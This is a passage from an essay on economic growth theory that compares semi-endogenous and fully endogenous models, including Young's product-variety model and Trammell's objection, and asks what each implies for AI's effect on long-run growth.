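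Jones's semi-endogenous alternative still needs something that grows exponentially, which for him is population. Cell division provides a physical basis for assuming that population grows in proportion to its size, and research has no such basis for the equivalent assumption about knowledge. But cell division does not guarantee that population will keep growing. Dalgaard and Kreiner cite United Nations projections from 1998 in which the G7 countries have about as many people in 2050 as in 1998. If the number of researchers stops growing and AI does not add to research effort, growth in Jones's model fades away.

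## Later fully endogenous models and what they predict for AI

Even if ideas never got harder to find, AI would permanently speed up growth only if nothing in the economy offset the additional research. In the late 1990s, economists including Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt built such an offset into their models so that constant research effort would produce constant growth, as in Romer's model, but without the scale effect. In their models, a larger economy develops more products, so each product receives no more research than before.

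### Research per product

Young (1998), in *Growth without Scale Effects*, took the idea from Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who published a study of invention in 1935. Gilfillan had noticed that inventors often solve the same problem in many ways. One old book described 20 ways to do the job of the linkage James Watt designed to guide a piston rod, and another listed 18 radically different methods of contraception. A bigger market makes more of these parallel solutions profitable. Customers gain from the choice, but someone has to keep improving every version.

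The quality of each product grows at the rate δ·R/N, where N is the number of products. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, ten on each, and quality grows at 2 percent a year. AI then adds the equivalent of another 1,000 researchers. With 20 researchers per product, growth doubles to 4 percent. But launching new products is now profitable, so entrepreneurs do so until there are 200. Each product then has ten researchers again, and growth returns to 2 percent.

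The economy keeps a gain in the level of output. In these models, output per person is proportional to average quality times N^(1/(θ−1)), where θ measures how easily one product substitutes for another. With θ = 4, doubling the number of products raises output per person by 26 percent. If this doubling happens steadily over ten years, the temporary increase in research on each product adds a further 9 percent, leaving aside the effort of launching the new products. Doubling research therefore raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, even though β is zero.

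Young's equations show why the two effects cancel. To sell a product, a firm must first invest f·e^(μq) units of labour, where q is the ratio of the product's new quality to its old quality, and f and μ are constants. Firms raise quality until a further 1 percent improvement would raise the cost by the same percentage as it raises demand. That happens at q = (θ−1)/μ, which contains neither the population nor f. Doubling the population therefore doubles the number of products but does not change q. A subsidy that refunds the same share of every firm's R&D costs also has no effect on long-run growth, but one that pays more for larger improvements raises it.

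Young concedes that it is a knife-edge case for population size to have exactly zero effect on growth. If customers care less about quality when they have more products to choose from, a larger population lowers growth. If existing products make new ones cheaper to introduce, in proportion to their number, the scale effect returns. An AI system trained on the designs of every existing product might conceivably make new products cheaper in this way.

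### Tests of the theory

These models predict that the number of products rises in step with population. Laincz and Peretto, in a study that Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues cite, report that the number of American firms has grown in step with population, while the number of R&D workers per firm has stayed roughly stable. This fits the theory if the number of firms tracks the number of products, though one firm may sell thousands of products.

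Other studies test the semi-endogenous alternative. In that model, if research effort grows only a third as fast as before, the economy should eventually grow only a third as fast too. Ha and Howitt (2007), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, found that the growth rate of R&D input had fallen by two-thirds since the early 1950s, while productivity growth showed no trend. They also tested for cointegration, a stable long-run relationship between two series that both drift over time. If ideas get harder to find, the stock of ideas and research input should have such a relationship, but the data did not support one.

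A defender of the semi-endogenous model can reply that the adjustment is slow. In Jones's example from the previous section, growth takes 14 years to fall halfway to its new rate if β is 3, but about 40 years if β is 1. Half a century of data may not be enough to reject a β of 1.

Ang and Madsen (2015) covered a longer period, from 1870 to 2010, in 26 countries. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, report that Ang and Madsen estimated the exponent on existing knowledge at 0.98, which corresponds to a β of 0.02. Ang and Madsen concluded that growth in R&D due to population had been "neutralized by a proportional increase in product variety". *An empirical note on R & D growth models with regional implications* (2011) reaches the same conclusion using US data from 1960 to 2007. Klüppel and Knott (2023), whose work Almeida and colleagues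 also discuss, estimated a β slightly below zero, between −0.02 and −0.24. They still found that aggregate research productivity had declined, and suspected that firms had become worse at organising R&D.

The evidence is mixed. *Accounting for Productivity Growth*, a study of manufacturing across countries, found support for the fully endogenous account in South Africa's chemicals, machinery and steel sectors, but not in its other sectors. The statistical tests are also sensitive to how they are set up. For example, a test with too few lags can wrongly indicate that research intensity has no long-run trend, which would favour the fully endogenous account.

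A deeper problem is that these tests rarely count products. Studies in the tradition of Madsen's *Semi-Endogenous Versus Schumpeterian Growth Models* (2008) use population as a proxy for product variety, so anything else that grows with population and hampers research would pass the same test. For instance, Dinopoulos and Syropoulos proposed in 2007 that larger economies lose their additional research capacity to rent-seeking, meaning efforts to capture existing profits rather than create new ones. The distinction matters because AI might increase the number of products without increasing rent-seeking, or the reverse.

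### What AI would have to make cheaper

If AI has the same effect as adding people, the rise in growth fades as the number of products increases. Growth stays higher if AI causes a lasting increase in research per product or makes that research more productive. In Young's model, AI that makes every kind of investment in products cheaper lowers f. Halving f doubles the number of products but doesn't change long-run growth. AI that makes large improvements cheaper relative to small ones lowers μ, and even a small fall in μ raises growth a lot. If q starts at 1.02 a year, a 1 percent fall in μ raises growth from 2 to 3 percent.

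In the model of Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, where improvements to each product eventually run out, new firms do research to create products and existing firms do development to improve them. The speed at which firms improve their products is proportional to

(c_R/c_D)^(1/ζ)

where c_R is the labour needed to create a product, c_D sets the cost of development, and ζ measures how quickly the returns to development diminish. They do not model AI, but their results for subsidies carry over, because a subsidy and a fall in cost enter the equation in the same way.

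With their calibration to the US economy, where ζ = 1, a 10 percent fall in development costs permanently raises growth from 2 percent to almost 2.5 percent. By the same formula, halving development costs alone would raise growth to about 6.4 percent. A 10 percent fall in the cost of creating products instead lowers growth from 2 percent to about 1.6 percent, because more firms enter, each has a smaller market, and improving a product pays less. Growth doesn't change if both costs fall by the same percentage. Halving both would double the number of products and raise output by 26 percent, but growth would stay at 2 percent.

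The effect of AI therefore depends on which kind of research it helps more, which could vary by industry. A coding model can help a start-up build a rival app as easily as it helps the incumbent improve the original. Where a new product needs a factory or a clinical trial, AI may do more to improve existing products than to bring new ones to market.

If the number of AI researchers keeps growing, rather than rising once, the number of products also keeps growing, and the added variety raises growth for as long as this continues. This part of growth is semi-endogenous, even in a fully endogenous model. With θ = 4, each percentage point of growth in the number of products adds a third of a point to growth in output per person.

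### A ceiling on parallel research

Even if products did not multiply, more AI researchers might not help much, because some experiments must finish before anyone can design the next. Trammell and Korinek represent this with a growth rate proportional to f(R), where R is research effort and f rises with R but never exceeds a fixed maximum. If growth is 2 percent and the maximum allows 3 percent, even unlimited AI research would have only a modest growth effect, a permanent increase of one percentage point.

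How modest AI's effect would be depends on why growth has been flat. If crowding among researchers alone explains why a 23-fold rise in research effort since the 1930s did not speed up growth, the economy must already be near its ceiling, and AI could add very little. But if products multiplied so much that research per product hardly rose, the ceiling could still be far away.

The ceiling might also rise if better hardware keeps making automated researchers easier to run in parallel. Trammell and Korinek model this case with growth proportional to h(A)·f(K), where K is capital, including computers, and h(A) rises as technology improves. Growth could then accelerate without limit or level off, depending on the shape of h. They think economists can only speculate about that shape.

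Growth can still accelerate under a fixed ceiling on research if machines also take over production. Output is then roughly A·K, and the economy grows by building machines that build more machines, at a rate proportional to A. If A grows at a ceiling of 3 percent a year, the economy's growth rate also rises by 3 percent a year and doubles every 23 years. But this acceleration comes from automating production, which Romer's argument about research does not cover.

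### Shorter monopolies

In models of creative destruction, unlike in Romer's, an inventor earns monopoly profits only until someone develops a better version. If the yearly profit is π, the interest rate r, and the yearly chance of losing the market h, an invention is worth

π/(r + h)

With r and h both at 5 percent, an invention is worth ten years' profit. If innovation speeds up so that h rises to 15 percent, its value falls to five years' profit, and firms will invest only if it costs no more than that. More research capacity does not change this calculation unless it makes inventions cheaper relative to the profit they bring.

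Trammell and Korinek point out that innovation cannot keep accelerating forever in such a market, because the expected length of each monopoly would shrink to zero. Many models of this kind already treat capital as the only input to research, as if AI had replaced every researcher, yet they do not predict explosive growth.

AI could even lower growth. In the appendix to their chapter, Aghion, Jones and Jones consider innovation in two stages, where AI speeds up only one and people must still do the other. Rivals then arrive sooner, which shortens the monopoly that rewards investment in the human stage. Firms invest less in that stage, and on balance growth slows and could stop.

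That result requires people to remain essential to one stage and private profit to pay for the research. These models have no technological barrier to faster growth, so public funding or prizes could in principle support innovations whose monopolies would be too short to make them profitable.

### Trammell's objection

Philip Trammell has found a strange implication in nearly all second-generation models. If growth depends on research per product, the economy could grow faster by having fewer products. Take the 1,000 researchers and 100 products again, with θ = 4, and suppose the researchers can move freely between products.

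| Products kept | Researchers per product | Growth rate | Immediate fall in output | Years until output passes its old path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2% | None | – |
| 50 | 20 | 4% | 21% | 12 |
| 10 | 100 | 20% | 54% | 4 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 200% | 78% | 0.8 |

The larger the cut in product variety, the sooner its gains make up for its losses. Taken literally, with infinitely divisible products, the models imply that an economy could produce infinite output in arbitrarily little time by shrinking its range of products quickly enough. Researchers cannot switch fields overnight, but the models still imply an enormous gain from some reduction. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), a revision of a 2025 paper, Trammell calculates that permanently returning to early modern product variety would be worth as much as a roughly 100-fold increase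 in the level of output. Any country, or even a large firm or foundation, could have tried something like this by funding research on a narrow range of goods, so it is hard to believe that so large a gain was available all along.

Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes two ways to avoid the problem. In one, returns to research on a single product diminish severely, as they do in Young's model, the only model he found that avoids it. Concentrating researchers on fewer products then achieves little, as does adding automated researchers to existing products, so growth in efficiency stays under a ceiling. Trammell considered such severely diminishing returns fairly plausible in 2025, since no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes.

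In the 2026 revision he is more sceptical, calling such severe diminishing returns empirically questionable. He also notes that they almost rule out scale effects on their own. The multiplication of products would then have little left to explain. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues nevertheless adopt a version of this solution, after Trammell and Jones pointed out the problem to them. They cap how fast any product can improve, so the large gains from cheaper development in their formula would stop at that cap.

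The other possibility is that the economy really has been this wasteful. Every entrepreneur needs a monopoly on something, so researchers keep duplicating each other's work, and customers gain only a slightly wider choice of products. Automated researchers that coordinated well enough to concentrate on a few products could then produce explosive growth, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of several generations ago. Trammell thinks this possibility is much less likely. If it were true, the main obstacle to growth would be the patent system rather than a shortage of researchers.

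He still does not dismiss the school, because many growth theorists believe its account and he is reluctant to rule out a view that is common in its own field. He gives their number somewhat less weight because economists write more papers about theories that are hard to get to work. He also worries that AI forecasters in the effective altruism community have relied almost entirely on semi-endogenous models, partly by accident, because Jones shares their interest in AI and the long-term future.

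### Growth models with AI built in

Almeida and colleagues model AI as a separate stock of knowledge, M, that helps researchers use what people already know. The growth rate of general knowledge is

δ·R^λ·A^(ln(c + M/A) − 1)

so β is no longer a constant but equals 1 − ln(c + M/A). With the constant c at zero, β is 1 when the two stocks are equal and reaches zero, Romer's case, when AI knowledge is about 2.7 times as large as general knowledge. At the starting ratio they use in another simulation, where AI knowledge is only 2.5 percent as large, β would be about 4.7. AI could therefore move an economy from semi-endogenous to fully endogenous growth. But in the long run both stocks grow at the same rate, so the ratio may settle before it gets that far.

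In the simulation, the long-run growth rate of ideas starts near 15 percent and falls to about −3 percent by the end of the century, following projections of US population. The negative figures cannot be right, because the equation can only add ideas. Jones has shown that with a shrinking population, the stock of ideas would level off rather than decline.

They also examine a semi-endogenous version, in which AI and general knowledge each make research on the other more productive. With population growth of 1 percent, the growth rate of general knowledge settles at 1.6 percent and that of AI knowledge at 5.2 percent. Growth rates settle only if the product of the two β values, 3.1 × 0.4 = 1.24, exceeds the product of the two λ values, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Replacing 0.4, their figure for semiconductors, with the previous section's estimate of 0.2 lowers the first product to 0.62, and growth then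 accelerates without limit. Their conclusion that an explosion is not imminent therefore depends on an uncertain parameter, and on the assumption that only people count as researchers.

Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, start from an equation that looks like Romer's:

growth rate of A = f(x)·R, with x = d·A^ν/M

Here M is the level of AI technology, d and ν are constants, and x is the amount of refined knowledge that reaches human researchers after AI has filtered it. Research productivity, f(x), first rises with x, because researchers have more to build on, and then falls, because they have too much to absorb. AI improves at an outside rate m. In the long run x is constant, so A^ν must grow as fast as M, and the economy grows at

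m/ν

With ν = 0.8, increasing m from 1.6 to 2.4 percent a year raises growth from 2 to 3 percent. Yet faster AI progress can make each researcher less productive. When x is somewhat below its best level, AI discards information that would still have been useful, such as a solution from another industry. Mi and colleagues call this an "AI trap". More workers then move into research, which makes up for the loss, so long-run growth still rises.

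Despite its form, this model does not support Romer's argument. Doubling the number of researchers leaves long-run growth unchanged at m/ν. A one-off doubling of AI's level eventually multiplies A by 2^(1/ν), or about 2.4, after which growth returns to its old rate. If AI stopped improving, knowledge would accumulate faster than researchers could absorb it and growth would fade. By Groth's definition this is not fully endogenous growth, since it relies on AI progress from outside the model, much as Jones's model relies on population growth. The proof also rules out explosive growth by assuming that growth stays below the rate at which people discount the future.
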